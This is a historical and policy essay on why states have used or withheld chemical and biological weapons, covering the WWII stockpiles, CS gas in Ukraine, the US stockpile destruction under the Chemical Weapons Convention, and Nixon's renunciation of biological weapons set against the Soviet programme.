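This kind of bargain is easy to enforce because soldiers would almost certainly notice a gas attack. The chance of detection and retaliation would be close to 1, well above the 2/3 needed to deter cheating in the earlier two-period example. If retaliation is what restrained armies, we would expect them to have used gas only against enemies who could not respond with it.

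The political scientist Richard Price puts more weight on taboo. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, he traced its strength more to history than to law. The longer the weapons went unused, the more people believed that nobody should ever use them. The taboo also built on an older disgust at poison. Van Courtland Moon (2008), in *The development of the norm against the use of poison*, connects the modern rule with military manuals that treated poisoning as the conduct of a criminal rather than a soldier. A taboo should restrain a government even when its enemy has no masks or gas.

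Jeffrey Legro, another political scientist, argued in his 1995 book *Cooperation under Fire* that a military organisation prepares for the kind of war it believes in and neglects weapons that do not fit. On this view, gas might go unused even if political leaders wanted it, because nobody had trained or equipped the troops to use it.

### Why the European powers held back after 1939

Both sides in Europe stockpiled very large amounts of gas during the Second World War but hardly used it on the battlefield. All four explanations predict this, so scholars have long argued about the case. The reasons staffs and commanders gave are more informative than the outcome itself.

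Many armies doubted that gas was useful. In 1944 Churchill asked his planners whether it would help against the sites launching flying bombs at England. Meselson quotes their answer that it was "unlikely to be any more effective than bombing with high explosives". Hermann Ochsner, the head of Germany's chemical troops, told British interrogators much the same after the war. Churchill had asked for a cold-blooded calculation and dismissed moral objections as absurd, so the taboo did little to restrain him at that point.

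Governments also had to consider retaliation. Churchill in 1942 and Roosevelt in 1943 publicly threatened to answer gas with gas, which according to Meselson meant massive attacks on or near cities. He concedes that this threat played a part, but thinks military doubts about gas had already kept interest low. Devereaux goes further and doubts that Stalin was worried about escalation when German troops were close to Moscow. But even a government that desperate may not want to face gas attacks as well.

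Germany had several reasons for not using gas in World War II. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, notes that many of Germany's newest agents were not ready when the war began. Quick victories with tanks and aircraft then made gas seem unnecessary, and raw materials ran short. He adds that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced at least the armed forces. Germany had invented nerve agents without the Allies' knowledge, but Hitler's advisers reportedly assumed that the Allies had them too, so a capability the Allies lacked may have helped deter Germany.

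The American war against Japan is harder to reconcile with Devereaux's argument. By 1945 Japan had little means of retaliating against the United States, and its soldiers on Iwo Jima and Okinawa were fighting from static positions in caves and bunkers. Meselson writes that gas could be much more effective than explosives against unprotected troops in foxholes. Japanese soldiers had masks, but their protection was probably not good enough to make gas pointless. The United States still did not use it. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, treat such cases as evidence that deterrence alone cannot explain restraint and that norms also contributed.

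*Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* reports a 1944 survey of American enlisted men in Hawaii that gives some idea of that norm. Up to 91% supported using gas against Japan, but only 24% wanted to use it first, and the other 67% favoured it only in retaliation. Troops who had been through tear gas in training were less keen. Most of these men, then, did not consider gas taboo, but they seem to have believed in roughly the rule set by the Geneva Protocol, which their country had not ratified. Enlisted men did not make the decision, however, and until Germany surrendered, American leaders also had to worry that using gas in the Pacific would lead to its use in Europe.

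### The same governments facing different enemies

Several governments have used gas in one war and withheld it in another, which allows a fairer test than Europe does.

| Government | Used gas against | Did not use it on any scale against |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Britain and the United States, 1940–43 |
| Japan | China, 1938–42 | the United States, 1941–45 |
| Egypt | Yemeni royalists, 1963–67 | Israel, 1967 and 1973 |
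| Iraq | Iran, 1983–88, and Iraqi Kurds, 1988 | the American-led coalition, 1991 |

A belief that gas is wrong in itself cannot explain this, since the same rulers made both choices, often within a few years. But their enemies differed. Those in the middle column had few or no masks when the attacks began and little ability to hit back, while those in the right-hand column were better protected and could retaliate severely, though not always with gas. Either uselessness or deterrence could therefore explain the choices, and the table cannot distinguish between them.

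Iraq turned to gas after its invasion of Iran had stalled and Iran was attacking with waves of poorly armed infantry. According to the Carnegie Council, Iran says 60,000 of its soldiers were treated for exposure. But Meselson judged that gas had only a minor effect on the outcome, because it caused a very small share of Iran's battle casualties and Iraq had far more armour, artillery, aircraft and money. Gas was more destructive against people with no protection. In March 1988 Iraqi forces gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing up to 5,000. American officials, who were hostile to Iran, suggested publicly that Iran might have been responsible. The taboo on gas neither stopped Iraq from using it nor led other governments to punish Iraq much.

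Syria's government used sarin on a suburb of Damascus in August 2013, killing over 1,000 people, mostly civilians. Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the attack had, if anything, strengthened the taboo, because both sides denied using gas and the outcry was widespread. Denial shows that a government expects to suffer consequences if it is found out, but it is weaker evidence that anyone in that government thinks the act wrong.

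The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria agreed to join the convention and surrender its declared stocks. Mauroni (2016), in *Syria Hasn't Degraded Deterrence and Nonproliferation Regimes*, called this a success for deterrence. He also noted that the Pentagon had listed 25 countries as developing or acquiring chemical weapons in 2001, and that the number had fallen below five by 2016. But in April 2017, less than a year after he wrote, Syrian forces used sarin again, at Khan Sheikhoun. American officials thought the government was short of soldiers and used gas to make up for it. This fits Devereaux's account of an army so short of modern munitions that its alternative to gas was a barrel packed with explosives and scrap.

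*Long Ignored* (Cross, 2017) describes a case in which poison was more effective. In the 1970s, the white-minority government of Rhodesia secretly used poisons and biological agents against guerrillas. If the Rhodesian sources are credible, the programme at times killed or injured more guerrillas than conventional operations did. Poison added much to what conventional forces could do there, because it reached guerrillas whom soldiers had trouble finding. Cross found no evidence that officials had debated how other countries might react. Rhodesia was already under international sanctions and had little left to lose.

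Cross concludes that a credible threat of force is probably the only thing that prevents such use. His cases show that norms fail to restrain isolated governments fighting for survival. However, he mostly studies governments that used poison, and a claim about what restrains governments also needs evidence from those that held back. The United States used no lethal gas in Korea or Vietnam, though it often fought troops with little protection and, in Vietnam, guerrillas who had no gas with which to retaliate. Devereaux would say that it had better weapons, but American forces used large amounts of CS tear gas in Vietnam, so they saw a use for gas and still kept to the non-lethal kind. Something like a norm probably restrained them, though fear of political damage would have led to the same behavior.

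An article in War on the Rocks argues that governments respond more strongly when chemical attacks harm people in Western countries. If so, the norm protects people least in poor countries, where masks are also scarce.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine tests these explanations on two large, well-equipped armies. The front has moved slowly for years, and soldiers again spend long periods in trenches and dugouts. Gas did most of its damage in these conditions in 1915–18.

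In three inquiries, OPCW-designated laboratories have found the tear gas CS in samples from the front in Ukraine. The first inquiry concerned an attack near Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region, on 20 September 2024. The second covered three incidents the following month, and every grenade tested contained CS or traces of it. In 2025 the laboratories found CS in seven more samples, including the remains of a drone, and the OPCW blamed neither side (The Sun Malaysia, *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples*).

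In November 2026 the OPCW circulated Ukraine's investigation of the Illinka attack, which concluded that a Russian drone had dropped a CS grenade on Ukrainian border guards. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) describes it as the first investigation to link the gas to the Russian military. The OPCW gave technical help and found that Ukraine's handling of evidence met its standards. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026) stresses that the OPCW did not itself say who was responsible.

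Ukraine now counts more than 14,000 cases since 2022 in which Russian forces used munitions with riot-control agents or other toxic chemicals, according to the Reuters report in Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). Nobody outside Ukraine has checked the total. Earlier totals suggest that the pace has slowed. Ukraine's delegation to the OPCW reported over 4,950 cases in November 2024, and Ukraine's defence ministry reported over 9,000 the following July. By early 2026 the count had passed 12,500, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session*. These totals imply roughly 500 new cases a month between the first two counts, 450 between the next two and 200 since. The totals are rounded, so the monthly rates could be inaccurate, especially the last, and soldiers may be reporting fewer cases.

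In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence agencies said they could confirm that Russia was also using chloropicrin, a First World War choking agent more dangerous than CS (Dutch Ministry of Defence, *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine*, 2025). The convention lists chloropicrin, so no one can defend it as a riot-control agent. However, all three OPCW findings are of CS, and the agencies have not published their evidence. Reuters said in *Russian use of chemical weapons against Ukraine 'widespread', Dutch defence minister says* (2025) that it could not verify the use of banned chemicals by either side.

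Russia denies all this and accuses Ukraine of the same. Its envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, called the figure of 14,000 "mythical" and said that Kyiv's sponsors were hiding Ukrainian use of poisons, according to the state agency RIA Novosti (*Спонсоры Киева пытаются скрыть преступления, заявил постпред России в ОЗХО*, 2026). He also claimed that Ukraine's 79-page report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, *Ukraine’s own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026). Russia says that Ukrainian forces used chloropicrin on 6 January and 17 April 2026, according to Russian state television's website (Алешин, *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия*, 2026). Ukraine has consistently denied such charges.

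Ukraine's accusations are better supported than Russia's. In 2024 the OPCW called both sides' accusations insufficiently substantiated, but since then its laboratories have repeatedly found CS at Ukrainian positions, and two Western governments say their own intelligence shows Russian use. In May 2023 Meduza reported that a Kremlin-backed news channel had described Russian troops using tear gas grenades. Russia has therefore very likely used CS, but how often it does so and whether it has used chloropicrin are much less certain.

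By July 2025 Ukraine had attributed at least three deaths directly to the gas. But the Dutch Ministry of Defence says it has led indirectly to far more, by driving soldiers out of cover so that Russian troops can kill them with ordinary weapons. Meselson had seen the same pattern in Vietnam, and wrote that armies have nearly always used non-lethal gas alongside lethal weapons.

This exposes a gap in the argument that armies gave up gas because it was useless. Devereaux compares a ton of gas with a ton of explosives, as if an army had to choose between them. In a trench war the two work together, because a dugout that protects soldiers from explosives can become unbearable when it fills with gas. Masks should still protect against CS, a tear gas, so it presumably works mainly on soldiers who don't get theirs on in time. Even a small effect may be worth having, since tear gas is cheap and Russia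 already has it.

Russia has still not used nerve agents in Ukraine, which fits Devereaux's argument better. Ukrainian soldiers can protect themselves against them, and when he wrote in 2020 he saw no sign that Russia was preparing to use lethal agents in battle. Russia may also fear how NATO countries would respond. It probably does not fear retaliation in kind, because Ukraine has no known stock of lethal gas. The taboo may help explain why Russia denies using even tear gas.

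Legro described how Germany's military organisation discouraged the use of gas, but Russia's now encourages it. The Dutch and German agencies say that Russia's commanders and chemical defence troops support the attacks, and that gas has become standard practice. The head of Dutch military intelligence told Reuters that Russia was also recruiting scientists and expanding its research. An army that uses gas routinely may keep using it even where the benefit is small.

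Iklé's question of what happens after detection has been only partly answered. Ukrainian prosecutors have named a Russian regimental commander as a suspect, but he has not stood trial. On 25 November 2026, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and asked that the OPCW's own procedures be used to identify those responsible. A full OPCW investigation can begin only if a member state requests one, and as of July 2025 none had.

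## How the United States came to destroy its chemical weapons

The United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons in July 2023. Gas had lost most of its battlefield value decades earlier, because masks and suits were cheap and explosives could do the same job. But when Congress first ordered the Pentagon to destroy the stockpile, in 1985, it intended to replace the old gas weapons with better ones. The replacement programme ended only after 1990, when the United States began making agreements with other countries to give up chemical weapons altogether.

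### A stockpile past its usefulness

The United States made chemical weapons from the First World War until 1968. Between 1967 and 1970, the Army disposed of thousands of tons of them by loading them onto old ships and sinking the ships, a practice Congress banned in 1972. The stockpile once reached nearly 40,000 tons, and about 30,500 tons remained in 1986, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which reviews the Army's plans for destroying it.

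Most of what remained would have been of little use in a war. Rouse's *The Disposition of the Current Stockpile of Chemical Munitions and Agents* reports that the Army judged 10% of it useful for retaliation, 18% of limited use, 11% of no use and 61% not in a useful form, presumably because much of it was stored in bulk containers. The guns and aircraft that delivered some of the weapons were no longer in use. The spray tanks fitted only the F-4 and older aircraft, and a pilot had to fly slowly, low and straight over the enemy to use one.

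The M55 rocket caused the most trouble. The Army declared it obsolete in 1981 but still had 478,000 of them, filled with the nerve agents sarin and VX. Sarin was corroding the aluminium warheads, and Rouse described a small risk that leaking agent would weaken a spring in the fuze and leave the rocket armed. Storing and guarding the whole stockpile cost about $63.8 million a year.

### A law to replace the old weapons

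In November 1985 Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to destroy, by 30 September 1994, all the lethal chemical weapons the country then had. The original wording, preserved in the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (1994), required destruction "in conjunction with the acquisition of binary chemical weapons" for the armed forces.

A binary weapon holds two chemicals that are much less toxic than the nerve agent they form when mixed. *Chemical Weapons* (1990), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, describes the Army's artillery version. The shell held two canisters with thin discs between them. The discs burst when the gun fired, and the chemicals mixed during flight to make sarin. Before use, the Army stored one canister apart from the shell so that a thief or an accident could not easily bring the two chemicals together.

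Other parts of the 1985 law also treated the binary weapons as replacements. If the new weapons arrived late, the Secretary could put off destroying up to 10% of the old stockpile, as he could in a war or national emergency. The law also forbade the government to acquire any lethal chemical weapon that was not binary, except for research or intelligence work. In 1983 Congress had required the Pentagon to disable one serviceable old shell for every binary shell or bomb it made. In 1987 Congress declared that American gas weapons should stay in Europe unless binary ones replaced them there at the same time.

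Congress expected the new weapons to cost more than destroying the old ones. GAO's *Cost Estimates for Demilitarization and Production* (October 1985) reported that the Army estimated destruction would cost about $1.7 billion, and that a commission projected a cost of $2.749 billion for three binary systems over eight years.

Many members of Congress disliked the binary programme, though. Hamm (1986), in *U.S. Chemical Weapons Are Needed to Deter Moscow's Poison Arsenal*, reported that they had blocked the first $21.7 million for shells until October 1986, while the Pentagon met three conditions. The law also provided that if the United States ratified a treaty banning possession of chemical weapons, the treaty's deadline for destruction would replace the one Congress had set.

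### How the replacement ended

The United States resumed producing chemical weapons in 1987, after an 18-year halt. As of November 1989, the Pentagon planned to have about 6,600 tons of binary agent by 2000, in artillery shells, rocket warheads and an aircraft bomb called Bigeye. The once-secret plan, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Report on Plans for Modernizing a Substantially Reduced Binary Stockpile* (1989), gave elimination as the ultimate goal but still included a modern reserve of 500 tons eight years after a global ban took effect.

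The plan was already in trouble. Only the shell was in production, and it was behind schedule. GAO found that the company making the canisters could not keep up, and that a new chemical plant in Arkansas might not get enough of one ingredient to operate. Commanders regarded Bigeye as the key to deterrence because aircraft could carry it anywhere in the world, but Congress had twice refused to fund its production and demanded more tests. The Pentagon's planners eventually asked whether they could buy an air-delivered weapon at all.

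On 1 June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed an accord to stop making chemical weapons and cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each by the end of 2002. The accord, reproduced in the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Destruction and Non-Production of Chemical Weapons* (1990), provided for inspectors to be present continuously at the destruction plants. Under a later global convention both countries would cut their stocks to 500 tons each, and a conference of its members would then decide whether enough states had joined to justify destroying the rest. The majority at that conference had to include every state attending that had declared its weapons early and joined promptly, so the United States and the Soviet Union would in effect each have had a veto over giving up their last 500 tons.

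The following month Defense Secretary Dick Cheney cancelled the planned Bigeye tests, withdrew a request for about $140 million in production money and prepared to mothball the plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Prepares to Halt All Chemical Weapons Output*. GAO reported that the Pentagon wanted to keep the production lines on standby for possible future use.

Cheney acted before the accord was binding, and it never took effect. The two sides missed their December 1990 deadline for settling inspection procedures. Rebarber (1994), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, attributes this partly to turmoil in the Soviet Union and partly to progress on a global convention that would go further.

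After the Gulf War, Bush gave up the idea of a reserve. In *Statement on Chemical Weapons*, Bush (1991) promised that the United States would destroy all its stocks within ten years of the global convention's entry into force, and that from then on it would not use gas even in retaliation. Rebarber called this a unilateral concession, and it was one in that Bush no longer waited for every country with chemical weapons to join. But neither promise would bind the United States until the convention was in force, so the policy was closer to treaty restraint than to unilateral renunciation.

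Congress did not remove the sentence tying destruction to binary weapons until October 1992, more than two years after Cheney's decision and a month after negotiators in Geneva finished the convention. The 1994 edition of the U.S. Code still let the Secretary of Defense keep 10% of the old stockpile if binary weapons were delayed, though production had ended by then.

### What the convention requires

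The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Each member must declare its weapons and production plants within 30 days of the convention taking effect for it. The original members had two years to start destroying their weapons and ten years to finish. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) seal the stores, install monitoring devices and check the destruction.

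Chemical weapons are harder to monitor than battleships, which could be counted without inspectors. A plant that makes nerve agent can look much like one that makes pesticide, and some ingredients have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. Rebarber notes that a Belgian subsidiary of an American oil company delivered some to Iraq in the 1980s. The convention therefore sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how readily they can become weapons, with the strictest rules for the first. Inspectors routinely visit civilian plants that handle these chemicals.

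A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection, at short notice, of any site in that country, declared or not. The United States at first wanted inspectors to be able to go anywhere at any time, but later accepted a British proposal called managed access. This lets the host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the samples that inspectors analyse, provided it does not do so to hide a violation. Coe and Vaynman think arms control is rare because monitoring gives away other military secrets. Managed access addresses that problem, but a cheat can use the same precautions to hide a violation.

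No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. As Wittman's paradox suggests, we can learn little from that alone about how well the system works. Governments may have seen nothing worth challenging, or they may have feared embarrassment if they accused a country and inspectors found nothing.

### The argument in the Senate

The Senate took more than four years after the signing to approve the convention. Rebarber, writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued against it, saying that countries that wanted chemical weapons could stay out, as Syria and North Korea then intended to, and that inspectors would not catch a member determined to cheat. He proposed a new treaty modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the United States could keep a stockpile as a deterrent.

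Rebarber's argument depends on the United States needing chemical weapons to deter chemical attacks. But they may have added little for a country that already had nuclear weapons and the strongest air force in the world. Rebarber himself wanted the United States to reserve the right to answer a chemical attack with nuclear weapons in extraordinary circumstances. If the threat of nuclear or conventional retaliation was enough, keeping chemical weapons would add little even if every rival cheated.

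His argument about cheating was stronger, since no inspector can search a whole country for a few tons of nerve agent. That amount could kill many civilians but would do little against troops with masks. A state preparing for large-scale chemical warfare would need munitions, training and a supply of agent, and these preparations would be harder to hide.

Rebarber also objected to the burden on American chemical companies and to the cost of the new inspectorate, which he put at no less than $500 million a year. The OPCW's budget has always been far below that. His worry about enforcement was better founded. The convention's members can suspend a violator's privileges or restrict trade with it, but they must refer the most serious cases to the United Nations, where any permanent member of the Security Council can veto action. In November 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the inquiry that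 had blamed Syria for the sarin attack at Khan Sheikhoun.

Supporters of the convention pointed out that American law already required the Army to destroy the stockpile, so joining would mainly put other countries under the same obligation. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect.

### Sixteen years late

Destroying the weapons took far longer than anyone had planned. Congress had already moved its own deadline three times before the convention took effect.

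| Deadline set by | Date for finishing |
|---|---|
| Congress, 1985 | 30 September 1994 |
| Congress, 1988 | 30 April 1997 |
| Congress, 1991 | 31 July 1999 |
| Congress, 1992 | 31 December 2004 |
| The convention | 29 April 2007, later extended to 2012 |
| Congress, 2015 | 31 December 2023 |

Meanwhile the weapons were aging. The Army had said it could store them safely until 2004, but GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (1994) called this questionable, because the Army had relied on old data and had not analysed the leaking munitions.

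Some of the delay came from efforts to protect people living near the stockpiles. The 1985 law required maximum protection for the public and the environment, and in 1994 Congress barred the Army from moving stockpiled munitions across state lines. The Army had to build a plant in every state with a stockpile instead of sending everything to one or two sites. In Kentucky and Colorado, where residents objected to incinerators, it developed other methods.

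By December 2013 the United States had destroyed 90% of its most dangerous category of chemical weapons, according to NTI's *United States Chemical Overview*. But it had missed the extended deadline of 2012, which the law professor David Koplow treated as a breach of the convention in "Train Wreck: The U.S. Violation of the Chemical Weapons Convention" (2012). Other members complained but did not punish the United States. They could see that it was still destroying the weapons, and inspectors were there to confirm it.

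The whole programme cost around $40 billion, far more than the estimate of $1.7 billion, which GAO noted in 1985 might be off by as much as 30%.

The last weapon was an M55 rocket filled with sarin, destroyed at the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. The National Academy of Sciences had recommended in 1984 that the Army get rid of the M55s first. The United States destroyed its modern binary shells much sooner. The convention required it to destroy at least 201,728 of them by 29 April 1999, FAS reports, and it destroyed the whole stock of more than 258,000 that year. It helped that workers could take the shells apart without handling nerve agent.

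### Russia and Syria

OPCW (2023) announced that, with the destruction of the Kentucky rocket, its members had destroyed every chemical weapon they had declared. The announcement did not cover undeclared weapons, and *US destroys its last chemical weapons, watchdog hails milestone* (2023) noted that some states are believed to keep secret reserves.

Russia declared about 40,000 tons, the largest stockpile of any member, and the OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed it all. Soviet officials had reportedly given the Americans the same total in 1990, when the Pentagon's estimate was 75,000 tons, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). The Pentagon may have been wrong, but in March 2018 would-be assassins in England poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied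 it. The attack required too little agent to be evidence of a large hidden arsenal, but it suggests that Russia kept some ability to make or store nerve agents.

After Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, other countries removed and destroyed the roughly 1,300 tons of chemical weapons it had declared. Inspectors then spent years asking about gaps and inconsistencies in the declaration, and the 2017 attack on Khan Sheikhoun suggested that Syria still had sarin. In 2025, the government that replaced Assad's promised to help the OPCW find any remaining weapons.

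### Without the treaty

We can only infer what the United States would have done without the convention, but it would almost certainly still have destroyed most of the old weapons. Congress ordered their destruction more than seven years before the convention opened for signature, and the leaking rockets endangered Americans whatever other countries did. The work might have gone even more slowly, though, because Congress could have postponed its own deadlines without explaining itself to foreign governments.

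The binary weapons are harder to judge. The Pentagon wanted thousands of tons, but it probably would not have got them. In 1990 a Senate aide told the Los Angeles Times that Congress would almost certainly have cancelled the programmes if Cheney had not. But the aide spoke a month after Bush and Gorbachev signed their accord, so the prospect of Soviet cuts may have helped turn Congress against the weapons. The end of the Cold War would have weakened the case for them even without an accord.

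The United States would most likely have kept the binary shells it had already made and mothballed the production lines. The shells would have been a poor deterrent by the Pentagon's own standards, because it had concluded in its 1989 plan that a 5,000-ton stockpile with only one type of weapon would be militarily ineffective. But they were new, cheap to store and safer than the old weapons, so there would have been no urgent reason to scrap them.

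If so, the convention mainly changed the American arsenal by eliminating a small modern stockpile that the country would otherwise have kept. It also made disarmament harder to reverse by requiring members to destroy or convert their production plants. The Army demolished its own, including the binary plants it had once meant to keep on standby.

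## Biological weapons, renounced by one side and expanded by the other

The United States gave up its biological weapons more than twenty years before it agreed to give up its chemical ones, and it asked for nothing in return. President Nixon announced the decision on 25 November 1969, after his advisers concluded that the weapons would add little to an arsenal that already included nuclear bombs. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

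Biological weapons spread bacteria, viruses or other living agents to make people, animals or crops ill. Governments usually group them with toxins, the poisons that some organisms produce.

### The review of 1969

The American programme began in 1942 and had produced a large arsenal by the late 1960s, when the public was turning against it. Protesters objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 a nerve gas test in Utah went wrong and killed about 3,000 sheep. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), the biochemist Matthew Meselson had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against developing biological weapons. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and a former Harvard colleague of Meselson's, consulted him after the two met by chance at an airport.

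Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected more criticism, as Wampler documents in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001). The National Security Council staff summarised the results that October, describing biological weapons as hard to predict and impossible to confine to a target. The staff also considered them too slow for retaliation, because the United States would have to notice an outbreak, work out who had caused it and wait for its own attack to make people ill. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would probably make them redundant. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility".

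They saw little more use for agents meant to sicken people without killing them, which might help only if the United States used them first, against an unprepared enemy that could not retaliate. The agents also decayed in storage, so the Army had to keep replacing them.

Only the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, may have supported anything beyond defensive research. The president's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, wanted Nixon to renounce the weapons and publicise the decision widely, because he thought the public had become deeply sceptical of American policy on them.

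Kissinger set out the decision in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). The United States would renounce every method of biological warfare, dispose of its stocks and limit itself to defensive research. Scientists could still study the offensive aspects of biological agents, but only as far as they needed to design defences. Nixon extended the ban to toxins in February 1970. In a 2009 case study for the National Defense University, Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan describe the renunciation as the first time a major power had unilaterally abandoned an entire category of weapon.

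Protest explains the timing of the review, but it explains the result poorly. Critics had at least as much reason to object to chemical weapons, which had killed the sheep. Yet in the same memorandum Nixon kept lethal chemical weapons for retaliation and left American forces free to use tear gas and herbicides. The military saw a use for those. When the council met on 18 November to settle the policy, it mostly discussed chemical warfare, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs, which suggests they did not think they had given up much.

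### A weapon that worked

Nixon told the public that biological weapons were unpredictable and might cause global epidemics. Tucker called these reasons "demonstrably false" in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), a review of Ed Regis's history of the American programme. Field trials had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably in a wide range of conditions, and that an attack on an entire city was feasible. None of the diseases in the American arsenal spread from person to person, so they could not have started a global epidemic.

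The council's staff had called the weapons relatively unreliable, which is hard, but not impossible, to reconcile with the trials. A weapon may be able to kill much of a city's population and still be unreliable for a general who needs to know how many enemy soldiers will fall ill and on which day.

The United States had reason to give up biological weapons even if they worked, because they added little to a nuclear arsenal that could already destroy any city. Nixon apparently saw it this way. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the country would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

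A country without nuclear weapons would not have them as a substitute for biological weapons. In the earlier two-state game, a biological weapon might add a value of 2 for the United States and 5 for a poorer country, and cost both 3 to build. Rhodesia's government found a use for biological weapons against guerrillas.

Tucker thinks that American planners feared this, and that Nixon was trying to persuade other countries that biological weapons were not worth the effort. The motive makes sense, because a cheap weapon of mass destruction would help weaker states most. But the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the military argument. The council's staff noted that almost any industrial country could make the weapons, yet they did not list discouraging other countries as a reason to renounce them. Nixon could also hardly have persuaded the Soviet Union, which had been working on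 biological weapons since 1928 and could judge them for itself.

### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had already given up its own programme, and in 1969 it proposed a treaty banning biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time and opposed the proposal until 1971. It then negotiated the final text with the United States. The two governments dropped the ban on research and the provisions for on-site checks from Britain's draft. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

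The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents except in types and amounts that have a peaceful or protective purpose. This exception lets vaccine research continue, but it means that whether a laboratory is breaking the rules can depend on what its owners intend. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself there. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has routine inspections, came into force 22 years after this one.

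American officials had little reason to hold out for better verification. They had decided to destroy their own weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, and they did not think Soviet biological weapons would add much to the danger from Soviet missiles. In the game's terms, they thought both V, the weapon's value to its owner, and L, the harm from a rival's weapon, were small.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention probably could not have included inspections. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspections on its territory, and the partial nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground tests largely because the two sides could not agree on how to inspect for them. British officials also doubted that anyone could verify a ban on weapons that a small laboratory could make. The realistic alternative to a treaty without inspections may therefore have been no treaty.

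### The Soviet programme

The Soviet government hid much of its biological weapons work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, according to Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history of the Soviet effort. Biopreparat ran a top-secret programme, code-named Ferment, to apply genetic engineering to weapons. The military had its own research, production and testing under a small group in the General Staff, according to CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland. Biopreparat and the military together employed tens of thousands of people.

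With no inspectors, any government that wanted biological weapons could expect to gain by cheating. If Soviet leaders saw a 1 in 10 chance that the United States would catch them and rearm in response, cheating was worth 3.4 in the earlier two-period example, while complying was worth 0. Even 1 in 10 may be too high, since the United States had destroyed its stocks and did not want to replace them.

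The secret nearly came out in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation the following year, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials did not believe them but had no right to inspect the site. Meselson, who had advised Kissinger a decade earlier, could only study the case from a distance, and he thought the Soviet account plausible for much of the 1980s. He changed his mind after leading a team to the city in 1992. With a few weeks of access, he could interview families and map where the victims had been, which largely settled the question.

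Other governments learnt the scale of the programme mainly from defectors. The director of a major Biopreparat institute defected in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, followed in 1992. That year President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to end.

### Why the Soviet Union expanded it

Soviet leaders may not have believed that the United States had really stopped. From the late 1960s, American intelligence agencies fed the Soviet Union false reports of a hidden American programme, partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the FBI and the CIA. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as calling the campaign "a horrendous mistake by the United States". They think it may have strengthened a belief that Soviet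 leaders already held. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they also say that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing the same.

The United States also gave the Soviet Union some grounds for suspicion. It kept part of its defensive research secret, and Kissinger's memorandum allowed that research to cover offensive questions. In 1975 a Senate inquiry revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins in violation of Nixon's order. Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped motivate the Soviet programme. This one came too late to start the expansion, which was under way by 1974, but may have helped sustain it.

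Soviet officials may also have thought the weapons more useful than the Americans did. In 1969 the National Security Council staff described a biological attack during or after a nuclear exchange as a credible but tenuous threat, and Soviet planners may have taken the idea more seriously. They do not seem to have wanted the weapons for deterrence, since a secret arsenal cannot deter an enemy.

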